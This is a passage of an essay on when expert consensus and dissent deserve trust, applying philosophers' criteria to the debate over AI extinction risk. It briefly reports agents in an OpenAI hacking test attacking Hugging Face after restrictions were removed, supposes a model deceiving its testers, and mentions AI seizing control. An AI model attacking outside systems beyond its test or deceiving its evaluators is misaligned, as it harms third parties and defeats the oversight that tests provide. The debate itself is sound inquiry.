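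In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor start from economic history. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and the slow process of people and organizations changing their habits. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. Safety concerns slow adoption further in risky work. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

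They also consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. They focus instead on power, the ability to change one's surroundings, which they say people gain by using tools. So, as Grace did, they compare an advanced AI with people who have AI to help them, not with people working unaided. They expect capabilities to keep growing and would use audits, monitoring and restricted access to limit what systems can do with them. They also made testable predictions that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

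*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, restates the thesis that AI's risks and benefits arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, so society has many chances to intervene. According to the guide, self-improving AI probably won't change this, because better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the system. A footnote concedes that the thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does begin to improve itself.

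Cal Newport, a computer scientist, takes a harder line in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He was responding in September 2026 to Anthropic employees who had said online that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. He answers that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, or whether one is possible, and that enlarging today's language models will not be nearly enough. AI companies reply that their models will work out the missing steps themselves, a story Newport says futurists have been telling since the 1960s.

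Newport still thinks the belief in superintelligence is dangerous. That summer, during an OpenAI hacking test, the agents being tested attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By his account, OpenAI had removed restrictions and contained the agents poorly because it saw the test as a milestone toward superintelligence. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental driverless cars onto the interstate, hoping one will get through without crashing. He expects more incidents of this kind, not extinction, and he wants outsiders to restrain OpenAI and Anthropic.

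Newport's most confident claims are his least convincing. He does not name the missing innovations, and a prediction is not false just because it is old. One reader told him that his claim might have sounded more reasonable in 2024. But the Hugging Face attack, which he treats as ordinary negligence, is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, because the harm came from a developer's own testing and not from a product in use. They could reply that connecting agents to the outside world is a form of deployment, and that they recommend better containment. In that case, some of what companies call development already carries the risks of deployment.

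These skeptics also disagree with one another. Newport's argument depends on current methods falling short. Narayanan and Kapoor say theirs does not, and they found it strange that disappointment with GPT-5, a model OpenAI released in 2025, had brought them new readers. Proof that language models could reach superhuman ability would refute Newport's argument but not Narayanan and Kapoor's, which is about slow adoption.

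### Longino's four norms

Mill explains why believers should listen to critics, but not how a whole field can arrange to do so. The philosopher Helen Longino took up that problem in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) and *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002). She argued that data support a theory only given background assumptions, and that people who share an assumption can hardly notice it. In her view, a community therefore achieves objectivity, in degrees, by exposing its work to people with different assumptions. She proposed four norms for such a community: venues for criticism, uptake of criticism, shared standards, and tempered equality of authority.

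Venues are public places where criticism gets the same respect as original research. The AI debate has many places to publish, mostly blogs, newsletters and forums, but few people whose job is to check what appears there. AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, came with five appendices of supporting research. *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* quotes a critic called titotal, who had been content to wait for the predictions to fail but changed course as the scenario kept spreading, helped by a video with millions of views. The same article calls traditional peer review "completely broken here". If critics read only what becomes popular, they may never examine the arguments that convince a few influential people in private.

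Uptake means that criticism can change what the community believes. Skeptics of AI risk do get answers. In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) replied to Grace point by point, contending that existing work already dealt with her objections or that the objections did not apply to a slightly different version of the argument. In *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments*, a writer who thought all three steps of the argument likely went through her list looking for a reason to reconsider. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses. But answering critics does not by itself amount to uptake. If an objection fails only against a revised version of the argument, it has succeeded against the original, and people who warn about AI should stop using the original.

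The AI debate falls furthest short on shared standards, without which neither side can tell when an objection has succeeded. In *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a Finnish skeptic demands the kind of evidence that careful policymakers use, namely studies that other researchers have scrutinized and reproduced. The skeptic dismisses scenarios such as AI 2027 as stories supported by homemade models, and cites a local saying that a skilled Excel user can justify any decision, since supporters and opponents of a railway can each adjust the assumptions until they get the numbers they want. In a discussion that ran into January 2026, a commenter replied that benchmarks and measured trends are evidence too, even if weak, and that doing nothing is also a decision. The skeptic answered that the real alternative is to spend the money on a cause with better evidence.

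Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar difficulty with the AI 2027 team, who ask them what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045 and see the lack of a scenario in their work as a defect. Narayanan and Kapoor think such scenarios make sense only to people who already expect superintelligence. They would rather agree on indicators to watch, and they plan to turn a leaderboard they run for AI agents into an early warning system. Until the two sides agree on indicators like these, a published correction will mainly persuade readers who already share the corrector's view of what counts as evidence.

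Under Longino's last norm, tempered equality of authority, everyone with something relevant to say gets a hearing, and their standing depends on the quality of what they contribute, not on rank or wealth. The norm applies to both sides, so a machine-learning professor's prizes do not excuse a failure to read the arguments, and a safety researcher cannot simply dismiss an economist who doubts that companies can reorganize quickly.

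### A subject without a field

Tempered equality works only if people can recognize competence, and that is difficult for the field's central forecast. In *AI Timelines*, Holden Karnofsky estimated the chance of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that paid for much of the research he relied on. Making such estimates requires comparing computers with brains, projecting the cost of training, asking whether the economy could grow by 30% a year, and examining how earlier predictions about AI turned out. Those tasks belong to neuroscience, computing, economics and history, and no job or credential covers them all.

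Karnofsky doubts that forecasting AI suits an academic discipline. It seems to him more like predicting who will win an election than like political science, which studies how governments and citizens interact. He also warns against relying on AI researchers alone, because they know only part of the picture, as solar and oil companies do with climate forecasts. He concludes that his claims neither contradict an expert consensus nor have the support of a robust one. He agrees with skeptics that the discussion is too small, homogeneous and insular.

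Yampolskiy's preferred experts, the safety researchers, are selected for belief in the danger, and a simple example shows how much that matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people study the argument for extinction risk, that it convinces 100 of them, and that those 100 become safety researchers. A survey of safety researchers would then show nearly unanimous belief. It would show the same if the argument were unsound but appealed to one reader in ten. Agreement supports a claim only to the extent that this ratio exceeds 1:

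P(agreement if the claim is true) ÷ P(agreement if the claim is false)

When people enter a field because they believe the claim, both probabilities are close to 1, so their ratio is too. The survey would need to include the 900 people who were unconvinced and did something else.

This objection weakens arguments based on how many researchers hold a view, but it does not show that the safety researchers are wrong. It also applies to AI developers, whose optimism partly reflects who applies for the job, since people who think AI is dangerous are less likely to take a job building it. The objection does not apply to results that outsiders can check. If a safety researcher reports that a model deceived its testers, a skeptic can repeat the experiment.

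Reviewers from other fields partly avoid this problem because they did not choose their careers because of the argument. Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews of its reports from economists, machine-learning researchers and others. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a critique of his piece, judged the reviewers credible for all but two of the reports and found his probabilities reasonable in light of the reports. The reviews do check individual steps, but they provide much less scrutiny than a large, independent field would, and the organization that wanted the answer arranged them.

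### Trust

A campaign that presented extinction from AI as settled science would claim more than anyone can support. Listeners who believed it and later learned that qualified people had disagreed all along would have reason to doubt the campaign's other statements, including the well-supported ones.

Even a cautious statement can have this effect once people remember it as a prediction. In Freethink's *The AI vibe shift*, a writer who always found the existential threat fanciful points out that developers have trained models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, once the supposed threshold of danger, and that anyone can download some of them. The US government used that figure in 2023 to decide which developers had to report their work, not to predict disaster above it, but to the writer it looks like a failed warning.

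Admitting an error can preserve some trust. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, published a forecast of the years to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor think he was remarkably accurate about the technology and mostly wrong about its effects on society, and they report that he conceded the second point in a discussion with one of them. In 2025 they were working with him and his co-authors on a joint statement of what they all agreed on. One friendly relationship between researchers is weak evidence about the wider public, but it shows that opponents can cooperate after one of them admits a mistake.

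### Objections to engagement

Engagement can also mislead the public, because a staged debate can create false balance just as a news report can. A skeptic with a weak argument gains standing just by being invited. Supporters of engagement can reply that it doesn't require a staged debate. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer moderated conversations, and had taken part in eight to ten within a year. The participants talk in private and edit the record before publishing it, so they can ask questions that might make them look foolish. This format solves most of the problem when a dispute really is open, because the disagreement the audience sees is real. It helps less with claims that the evidence plainly contradicts, because even a well-run conversation with someone who makes such a claim suggests that the matter is in doubt.

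Answering a claim also takes more work than making one. Newport can say in one sentence that superintelligence is many innovations away, but a proper reply would fill a long article. Likewise, a critic of AI 2027 has to take apart a forecasting model to dispute its story. Karnofsky says he and his colleagues first tried talking to AI researchers and economists, but found that they couldn't state their own argument precisely enough for anyone to attack it, which led them to produce the technical reports. His experience suggests that people who give a warning should do some of this work for their critics before complaining about the burden of replying.

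People who engage skeptics can reduce the work by looking early for the crux of the disagreement and by publishing answers that others can reuse. Longino's norm of uptake also helps because it applies to critics as much as to the people they criticize. A skeptic who repeats an objection without addressing the published reply has a weaker claim on anyone's time. Still, nobody can engage every skeptic, so somebody has to choose which ones deserve an answer.

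The hardest objection is that there may not be time to wait for a field to form. Karnofsky compares the arrival of transformative AI to a slow-motion COVID-19 pandemic with higher stakes, for which every extra year of preparation is valuable. He says that if greenhouse gas emissions had started to rise only recently and climate science did not exist, it would be foolish to wait decades for the field to form before cutting emissions. AI can also change faster than a field can form. As a small example, one of Newport's readers noted that the best models scored below 2% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3 early in 2026 and had solved it by September, although how completely depends on the software around the model.

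Marshall's two tests might never be met while the technology keeps moving, so the advice to hold back until experts agree fails if it means doing nothing in the meantime. This urgency is not an argument against engagement, and Karnofsky uses it to argue for more criticism. He wanted his hypothesis to become better known partly because a well-known claim attracts better rebuttals. Such publicity invites correction from skeptics rather than correcting them, as in the internet joke he invokes, that the best way to get a right answer is to post a wrong one.

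People who fear extinction could also start working with skeptics on precautions now, before they agree about the risk. Newport wants to restrain the companies although he thinks superintelligence is a fairy tale. The Finnish skeptic supports preparing for hypothetical AI threats as part of a country's general emergency preparedness. Narayanan and Kapoor favor building resilience against catastrophes whose form nobody can predict.

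Someone who wants a halt to the most advanced AI research has to persuade skeptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor, or persuade a government to act over their objections. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the two argue that drastic measures meant for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology.

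## When scientific agreement, and when dissent, deserves deference

A government that cannot judge arguments about superintelligence for itself will probably ask what most experts think, and so will most voters. That is a sensible start, but people agree for many reasons, only some of which make the shared opinion likely to be true.

Scientists sometimes agree because they imitate one another. The philosopher Alvin Goldman pointed out that when a group blindly follows a guru, its agreement deserves no more trust than the guru's own word. Fear can also produce agreement, as it did among Soviet biologists, who risked the Gulag if they rejected Trofim Lysenko's theory of biological adaptation. And sometimes scientists hide their disagreements because it is convenient. In 1956 leading American geneticists drafted a National Academy of Sciences report on atomic radiation that concealed major disagreements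 among them about safe doses. They worried that physicists would otherwise claim expertise on radiation safety, and they thought the public coped badly with scientific uncertainty.

### Three conditions for trusting a consensus

In *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), the philosopher Boaz Miller used these cases to ask when an outsider who cannot check a claim may believe it because the experts agree. His answer relies on inference to the best explanation. Someone who hears squeaking in the kitchen and finds chewed cheese and a hole under the cupboard concludes that there is a mouse, because a mouse best explains the evidence. Similarly, an outsider may trust a consensus if the experts' knowledge explains it better than luck, a shared error or convenience does. Miller proposed three conditions for ruling out those other explanations.

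One condition, which he called social calibration, is that the people who agree must mean the same thing by their words and accept the same basic assumptions and standards of evidence. Quantum physicists meet this condition even though they disagree about what their theory implies. Some believe in many worlds and others in hidden variables, but all use the same mathematics and get the same predictions, so their consensus covers those but not the existence of many worlds. The 1994 United Nations conference on population in Cairo did not meet the condition. Its final document used terms such as "family planning" and "women's empowerment" loosely enough for each delegation to read them in its own way. This let the delegates act as if they agreed, which may have been useful diplomacy, but nobody could learn anything about population from their acceptance of the text.

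Another condition is apparent consilience of evidence, meaning that several kinds of evidence, gathered by different methods, seem to support the same conclusion. A pattern that shows up under several types of microscope is probably in the sample and not a quirk of one instrument. Climate science meets this condition. When the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) said in 2013 that human influence on the climate was clear, it cited the rise in greenhouse gases, their measured effect on the planet's energy balance, the observed warming and the physics of the climate system.

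For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors wrongly agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. A prominent researcher had published what looked like a refutation of the rival theory, that bacteria were to blame, and its supporters had much lower standing. Physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive. Drug companies were selling antacids that patients took for years, and had little reason to welcome a cure that took a single course of antibiotics. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and cured himself with antibiotics to get the theory a hearing, and he and Robin Warren later won a Nobel Prize for their work. Miller argues that these influences were unrelated but all favored the acid theory. A large group of people with different biases can therefore agree on something false, so an outsider has to ask about the evidence as well as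 the people.

Miller's remaining condition is social diversity, which is needed because evidence can look varied and still have a common source. He imagines a consensus that secondhand smoke does not cause lung cancer, supported by both population studies and chemical analysis of the smoke. Then it turns out that tobacco companies paid for all of the studies. The evidence has not changed, but the funding now explains the agreement better than knowledge does. To be trustworthy, the consensus would have to include researchers without financial ties to the industry, and non-smokers as well as smokers. Miller also wants diversity to protect against biases that nobody has thought of, much as a randomized trial protects against unknown differences between patients. He gives the consensus that HIV causes AIDS as an example that arguably meets all three conditions.

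That example also shows how hard the conditions are to apply. Miller says that a consensus lacks consilience if its members ignore or suppress contrary evidence, but he also says that mainstream medicine suppresses and marginalizes the few scientists who deny that HIV causes AIDS. He can defend both statements only by adding that the dissenters' evidence is poor, which it is. But outsiders look to expert agreement so that they don't have to make that kind of judgment themselves. They can find out who funded a study far more easily than they can tell whether scientists were right to stop listening to a dissenter.

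Miller accepts that a consensus can meet his conditions to varying degrees, and that one that fails them may still be correct. Failing them means only that the agreement adds nothing to whatever reasons the experts have.

### A simpler test

The philosopher Peter Vickers offers outsiders a test of scientific claims that does not require them to look at the evidence. *What is future-proof science?* (Vickers, 2022) begins with a familiar argument against trusting scientists, that they were sure in the past and turned out to be wrong. Lord Kelvin, for instance, reportedly declared that physics had nothing new to discover, shortly before physics was transformed. Vickers replies that some claims are still safe. According to Durham University, where he teaches, the test requires that the relevant scientific community be large, international and diverse, and that at least 95% of its members be willing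 to call the claim a scientific fact. He says no claim that passed this test has ever been overturned.

It makes sense to require less than unanimity for a consensus. Miller gives the example of 100 people who each have a 95% chance of believing something. The chance that all of them believe it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, while the chance that at least 90 do is almost 99%. Requiring unanimity would disqualify nearly every real consensus. Complete agreement might even be a bad sign. The philosopher Finnur Dellsén has argued that coercion or groupthink explains it better than knowledge does.

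The historical record is the weak point in Vickers's argument. Large, international and diverse scientific communities are mostly recent, so few old theories could have passed his test and later turned out to be wrong. Hardly anyone polled scientists in the past, so we don't know whether 95% of stomach specialists in 1970 would have called the acid theory a scientific fact. Vickers could say that they would have been more cautious, or that they were not diverse enough to count, but that is easy to say now that the theory has been rejected. His rule is probably reliable for claims that pass comfortably, such as that HIV causes AIDS. It gives an outsider little help with a claim that is near the threshold, or one that nobody has polled the right people about.

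The people who answer a poll also have to understand its question in the same way. The philosopher Steve Fuller objected that pollsters do not check this, and that they can change the apparent extent of agreement by rephrasing the question. The best-known figure for scientific agreement comes from climate science, and people have cited it as the level of agreement on several different claims.

### Where the 97% comes from

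The 97% figure for agreement among climate scientists is older than the study that made it famous. In 2009 Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman published a survey of Earth scientists that included only 79 active climate researchers. Of the 77 who answered whether human activity was significantly raising global temperature, 75 (97%) said yes. A later analysis of public statements by climate scientists also produced a figure of 97%.

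Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*, counted papers instead of people. ("Anthropogenic" means caused by humans.) They searched for peer-reviewed papers on "global warming" or "global climate change" published from 1991 to 2011 and obtained 11,944 abstracts. Volunteers connected with Skeptical Science, two per abstract, rated what each one stated or implied about the cause of the warming, without seeing who had written it. The two raters initially disagreed about a third of the time, and settled those cases by reconsidering their ratings or passing them to a third person.

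The ratings came out as follows:

| What the abstract said about human-caused warming | Share of all abstracts |
|---|---|
| No position | 66.4% |
| Endorsed it | 32.6% |
| Rejected it | 0.7% |
| Uncertain about the cause | 0.3% |

To get the famous figure, Cook and his colleagues set aside the abstracts that took no position and divided the endorsements by what was left:

32.6 ÷ (32.6 + 0.7 + 0.3) = 32.6 ÷ 33.6 ≈ 97%

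Cook's 97% describes about 4,000 of nearly 12,000 abstracts, and the percentage depends heavily on which abstracts are counted in the total. The historian Naomi Oreskes had done a similar, smaller study in 2004, and Scientific American's *How to Determine the Scientific Consensus on Global Warming* reports its result as 75% of papers in support. None of the 928 papers in her sample rejected the consensus, so her result would have been 100% by Cook's method. Dividing by all the abstracts, as she did, would have lowered Cook's figure to 33%.

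Leaving out the abstracts with no stated position is reasonable if their authors thought the cause of warming was settled or irrelevant to the paper. A paper on how warming affects frogs doesn't need to explain what causes the warming. Leaving them out would be misleading if the authors had doubts they didn't state. Cook and colleagues could partly check this, because they also invited the authors to rate their own papers. The authors rated whole papers rather than abstracts, and the share with no position fell to about 36%. If many authors had left doubts out of their abstracts, these ratings should have revealed them, but 97.2% of the papers that took a position endorsed human-caused warming. Only about one in seven invited authors replied, and those who did may have been keener on the project than the others, so the check is useful but not conclusive.

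The economist Richard Tol made the most persistent criticism of the study. In *Comment on 'Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming'* (2016), he complained that the study omitted tests for systematic differences between raters and left many abstracts unaccounted for. He also said that it did not explain how Cook had kept the raters independent of one another or stopped early results from influencing later ratings. These were fair questions, because the raters were volunteers from a website devoted to rebutting climate skeptics. Tol objected to how the study measured the consensus, but he was not a skeptic and had written that he had very little reason to doubt that the consensus was correct.

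Cook replied the same year in *Consensus on consensus*, written with researchers who had conducted several other studies of climate opinion. They reported that between 90% and 100% of publishing climate scientists agreed, depending on the study, and that agreement rose with expertise. They said Tol had found lower figures because he included groups, such as economic geologists, who were not experts on the climate. They also argued that anyone who counted silence as doubt would have to conclude that geologists do not accept plate tectonics, because few geology papers affirm it. The reply leaves some of Tol's questions about the raters open, but they matter less because studies that did not use those raters gave similar results. In 2021 Mark Lynas, Benjamin Houlton and Simon Perry found only four skeptical papers in a random sample of 3,000 climate papers published since 2012, and put the consensus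 above 99%.

Agreement that rises with expertise would be weak evidence if people became experts because the argument already appealed to them, as may happen in AI safety. This is less of a worry in climate science, because so many of its results come from oceanographers, glaciologists, satellite engineers and others who did not need to believe in human-caused warming to enter their professions. Even ExxonMobil, which had good reason to prefer a different answer, expressed much less doubt in its scientists' papers than in its advertisements. The consensus meets Miller's conditions, which is a much stronger reason for an outsider to accept it than the count of abstracts.

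### What the 97% covers

Cook's raters looked for the claim that humans are causing global warming. Most of the endorsing abstracts only implied it, for example by treating cuts in emissions as a way to limit the warming. About a thousand endorsed it explicitly, and only 64 of those said that humans were the main cause. That number is small mainly because abstracts seldom say how much of the warming is due to humans and how much to nature, though critics have used it to argue that the real consensus is tiny. It does mean that the strong claim, that humans have caused most of the recent warming, depends more on the IPCC's assessments and on surveys of scientists than on the 97%.

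People who repeat the 97% figure often change the claim. Skeptical Science's list of myths applies it to climate experts, although Cook's study counted papers. The site's glossary mentions a consensus of more than 97% that carbon dioxide traps heat and that adding it to the atmosphere warms the planet. Many climate skeptics accept both points but dispute how large the effect is. Each version may be true, but a skeptic who notices the change can reasonably ask which claim the experts endorsed.

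None of the versions covers how much the planet will warm if carbon dioxide doubles, how fast the seas will rise, what the damage will cost, or what anyone should do about it. Scientists have good evidence on some of these questions and disagree about others. For more than three decades, official assessments put the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at roughly 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius. Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues argued in 1998 that this range had stayed stable partly because experts could interpret it differently, which is the same problem as in Cairo.

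When a consensus statement does cover the size of a danger, it may understate it. Several studies have found that IPCC reports underestimated emissions and sea level rise. One proposed reason is that scientists dislike false alarms more than missed dangers, and another is that they fear attacks from skeptics. If the second reason is right, hostile dissent can lead experts to understate a danger, and outsiders who defer to them will underestimate it too.

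### When dissent does harm

Dissenters corrected the error about ulcers, so a rule against dissent would be a poor way to protect science. But dissent can also waste researchers' time and frighten them away from certain conclusions. *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt* (Biddle and Leuschner, 2015) tries to say when it does. The paper starts with an offer that most people would feel was somehow wrong. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, offered $10,000 to scientists whose results contradicted the IPCC's latest report.

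Biddle and Leuschner found that the obvious explanations fail. Scientists often set out to get a particular result, and a desire for money or fame can help science by drawing people to neglected ideas. Dissent from people who care only about money or politics probably is harmful, but outsiders can rarely show that someone has no other motive, and some climate skeptics sincerely believe what they say. This is the same difficulty that Baum met when he tried to identify politicized skepticism. So Biddle and Leuschner looked at the research and its consequences, and left motives aside. In their account, dissent from a hypothesis harms science if all four of these conditions hold:

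- If scientists wrongly reject the hypothesis, the consequences outside science are likely to be severe.
- The research behind the dissent violates established conventional standards.
- The research avoids risks to producers at the expense of risks to the public.
- Those two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

The conditions draw on the idea of inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Evidence is never complete, so a scientist has to decide how much is enough, which depends on how serious a mistake would be. The philosopher Richard Rudner compared a claim that a drug has no serious side effects with a claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The claim about the drug needs stronger evidence because a mistake about it could do more harm.

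Research on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, shows how someone can abuse this freedom. In one review, 90% of government-funded studies of low doses linked the chemical to harmful effects, while none of the industry-funded studies did. Some industry researchers had tested it on a strain of rat that responds very little to estrogen, even though bisphenol A is dangerous because it resembles estrogen. This broke a rule of toxicology that test animals must be sensitive to the kind of substance being tested. It also made the researchers unlikely to find any harm the chemical was causing, which left the public at risk while the companies kept their sales.

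The four conditions describe harm under present circumstances. A physicist who broke the rules of the field to attack Einstein's account of simultaneity would be doing bad science, but would hardly slow physics down, because no industry or politician would spread the result. Climate skeptics have think tanks and newspapers to spread their claims. *On epistemically detrimental dissent*, by Le Bihan and Amadi (2017), goes further and attributes the harm to skewed research and effective publicity. They treat political motives and severe consequences as making harmful dissent more likely, but as neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

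Biddle and Leuschner's main example is the dispute over the "hockey stick", a graph by Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes in which northern temperatures stay fairly level for centuries and then rise sharply in the twentieth. Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick, neither of them a climate scientist, attributed the shape first to bad data and later to a statistical choice. According to Biddle and Leuschner, McIntyre and McKitrick first used an incorrect version of the data and later threw out a real pattern as if it were noise. Senator Inhofe nonetheless used their first paper to oppose a climate bill. In 2005 Joe Barton, who chaired the House energy committee, wrote to Mann demanding funding records, computer code and an account of his work for the IPCC. Mann had to hire lawyers and lost research time.

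The letters were plainly an attempt to intimidate Mann. But Biddle and Leuschner make the statistical dispute look more one-sided than it was, partly because they rely heavily on Mann's own book. A panel of the US National Research Council reviewed the dispute in 2006 and agreed with the critics that Mann's statistical method tended to bias the shape of the graph. It also found that the bias made little difference to the result and that the recent warming was unusual. The dissenters had identified a real but minor flaw, and politicians had used it as though it discredited the whole science. If someone had used the four conditions to silence McIntyre and McKitrick in 2005, climatologists would have lost a valid point about method.

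### Can anyone apply the criteria?

Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann think that nobody can reliably identify inappropriate dissent. In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), they argue that any criterion for it must identify the harmful cases, exclude the legitimate ones, and work early enough to guide a decision.

They argue that Biddle and Leuschner's criteria miss clear cases. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or who say that childhood vaccines are unsafe, threaten drug companies' profits, so their dissent does not protect producers at the public's expense. Even the climate dispute has producers on both sides, because companies that sell alternative energy gain when people accept the consensus. This objection is limited, since Biddle and Leuschner claimed only that their conditions were sufficient, not that all harmful dissent would meet them. The objection about standards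 is more serious, because the two sides in a scientific dispute often disagree about whether anyone has broken a rule. In the hockey stick dispute, for example, one group saw a signal where another saw noise.

Simpler criteria have the same problem. In an earlier article, *Are there limits to scientists' obligations to seek and engage dissenters?*, Intemann and de Melo-Martín (2014) rejected the proposals that a field need listen only to dissenters who respond to criticism, or only to those who share some of its standards. The first proposal resembles Longino's norm of uptake, and it leaves open who decides whether a dissenter has responded. Defenders of a consensus will usually think they have answered an objection before the objector does.

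In *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* (2021), Miller tried to repair the criteria by replacing the conditions about producers with broader ones. For him, dissent is inappropriate if it comes from a politically illegitimate process, such as massive lobbying, if it would distribute the risks of error unjustly, or if it uses standards of evidence that cannot serve their purpose. Scientists usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time. Miller says that 6% would have worked as well, but that 45% would not, because it would accept results barely distinguishable from chance. He also rules out studies designed so that they cannot produce an unwelcome result. In 2001 an industry researcher fed ladybugs corn genetically modified to poison rootworms, and after eight days almost all the ladybugs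 were dead. The researcher repeated the experiment, stopped recording after seven days, and concluded that the corn was safe for ladybugs.

This last condition is much easier to apply than the ones about justice and legitimacy, on which people disagree at least as much as they do about science. Another problem, which Miller points out, is that each side may accuse the other of imposing an unjust risk. As South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki based health policy on the belief that AIDS drugs caused the symptoms they were supposed to treat. Doctors believed that withholding the drugs endangered patients, while the dissenters believed that giving them did. Miller would adopt whichever view is more likely to be based on knowledge, which means applying his conditions for consensus again. This works for HIV, where one side has a consensus that meets those conditions, but his criteria don't settle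 whose risks to count when neither side has such a consensus.

People can still use the parts of these accounts that concern particular studies and conduct. Anyone with some training can see what is wrong with choosing an insensitive strain of rat or stopping an experiment on a convenient day, and correctors can say so in public without deciding whether the researcher is a denier. Correctors can also criticize undisclosed funding or a politician's threat to a scientist. These faults justify distrusting a study or condemning an act, but not ignoring everyone who shares the researcher's conclusion, since some of them may have better evidence for it.

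Intemann and de Melo-Martín go further in *Fighting Doubt by Promoting Warranted Trust*. They recommend working on the relationship between scientists and the public instead of targeting dissent, so that bad dissent does less damage. This is sound advice for the long run, but it works slowly. Someone who learns that a company's safety study stopped a day early should publish that now, and doing so may be one way scientists earn trust.

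### Those who warn of AI risk, and those who doubt it

To apply Miller's conditions to AI, an outsider first has to choose a claim, such as that advanced AI could well cause human extinction.

People who warn about AI risk differ widely on how likely disaster is. Thousands of them have signed open letters about making AI safe, but someone like Rohin Shah, who thought there was a 90% chance that things would go well by default, can sign the same letter as a person who expects disaster. They also mean different things by AGI and have different ideas of what counts as evidence, from detailed scenarios to controlled experiments. An open letter may therefore be closer to the Cairo document than to the mathematics of quantum physics. It can help people act together and is evidence that they share a concern, but a legislator cannot learn from it how large the signatories think the risk is.

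Their evidence is varied, but most of it supports claims other than extinction. Karnofsky used neuroscience, computing costs and economic history to estimate when transformative AI might arrive. Experiments and accidents such as the attack on Hugging Face show that AI systems can do things their makers did not intend. The argument that AI could cause extinction also assumes that such systems would seek control and be able to take it, and support for those assumptions still relies largely on the kind of reasoning Grace examined. She found gaps in it, and the replies to her were mostly further arguments. An outsider can fairly say that several kinds of evidence point to powerful and unreliable AI, but that they do not yet converge in the same way on extinction.

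Diversity is the condition that the warning community meets least well. Karnofsky conceded that it was insular, and his own foundation was a major funder. Miller's hypothetical consensus on cigarette smoke is an uncomfortable comparison. Even if the foundation wanted no particular answer, a shared funder and recruitment from a shared movement could explain some of the agreement. Executives who warn about their own products make the group more varied, but their warnings may also serve as advertising, and the history of the ulcer theory shows that a charity and a company can make the same mistake for different reasons. Support would be more convincing from researchers who had no ties to the foundation or the companies and were initially unpersuaded.

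The skeptics do no better as a body of experts, though for different reasons. They come from more varied backgrounds, including economics, computer science, translation and the AI companies, but they agree on little except what they reject. Newport relies on the limits of current methods, while Narayanan and Kapoor rely on slow adoption. Fuller would call the skeptics' agreement accidental, because each reached it separately and for reasons the others need not accept. Some skeptics have a financial interest in light regulation, and many machine-learning researchers share a training and a stake in their field's reputation.

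Some of their evidence is good. The history of electricity and the failure of the sepsis tool support the claim that new technology takes a long time to change how people work. That is relevant to how quickly AI will transform hospitals, but less relevant to what an AI company might do with a system inside its own laboratory, where no hospital has to adopt anything.

An outsider therefore has no good reason to defer to either group about extinction. This does not mean that extinction is unlikely or that the skeptics are wrong. By Miller's account, an argument can be sound even when agreement about it is not evidence for it, so the outsider has to weigh the arguments or act under uncertainty without waiting for someone to settle them.

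It also means that people who warn about AI cannot yet accuse their critics of harmful dissent in Biddle and Leuschner's sense. The stakes are high, and AI companies could keep the profits while the public bore much of the risk. But "dissent" implies a conclusion that most of a field accepts, and the criteria require the dissenter to have broken established standards. A company that ended a safety test just before its model began to misbehave would break an established experimental standard. Newport's essay breaks no such standard, because researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure the distance to superintelligence.

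## Which claims about AI risk experts agree on

Anyone deciding claim by claim whether to correct skeptics or engage them has to separate false claims from disputed ones, as Baum tried to do in 2018. He thought some claims about superintelligence were so plainly false that they could be corrected in the same way as the rumor that Barack Obama was born outside the United States. On other questions, he thought researchers had more work to do before anyone could say who was wrong. He accepted that there may be a continuum between false and disputed claims, and advised extra caution because superintelligence does not exist yet and few people study it.

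His main example of a clearly false claim was Pinker's remark that, as far as he knew, there were "no projects to build an AGI". Baum cited 45 in reply. The largest were DeepMind, which Google had bought for £400 million; OpenAI, then a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges; and the Human Brain Project, which had $1 billion from the European Union. DeepMind and OpenAI described their work as AGI, and either one is enough to refute Pinker's claim. A critic could still dispute the total, because the Human Brain Project was trying to simulate the brain and did not describe its work as AGI. AlgorithmWatch's *AGI and Longtermist Abstractions*, which is critical of talk about AGI, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as "confident we know how to build AGI".

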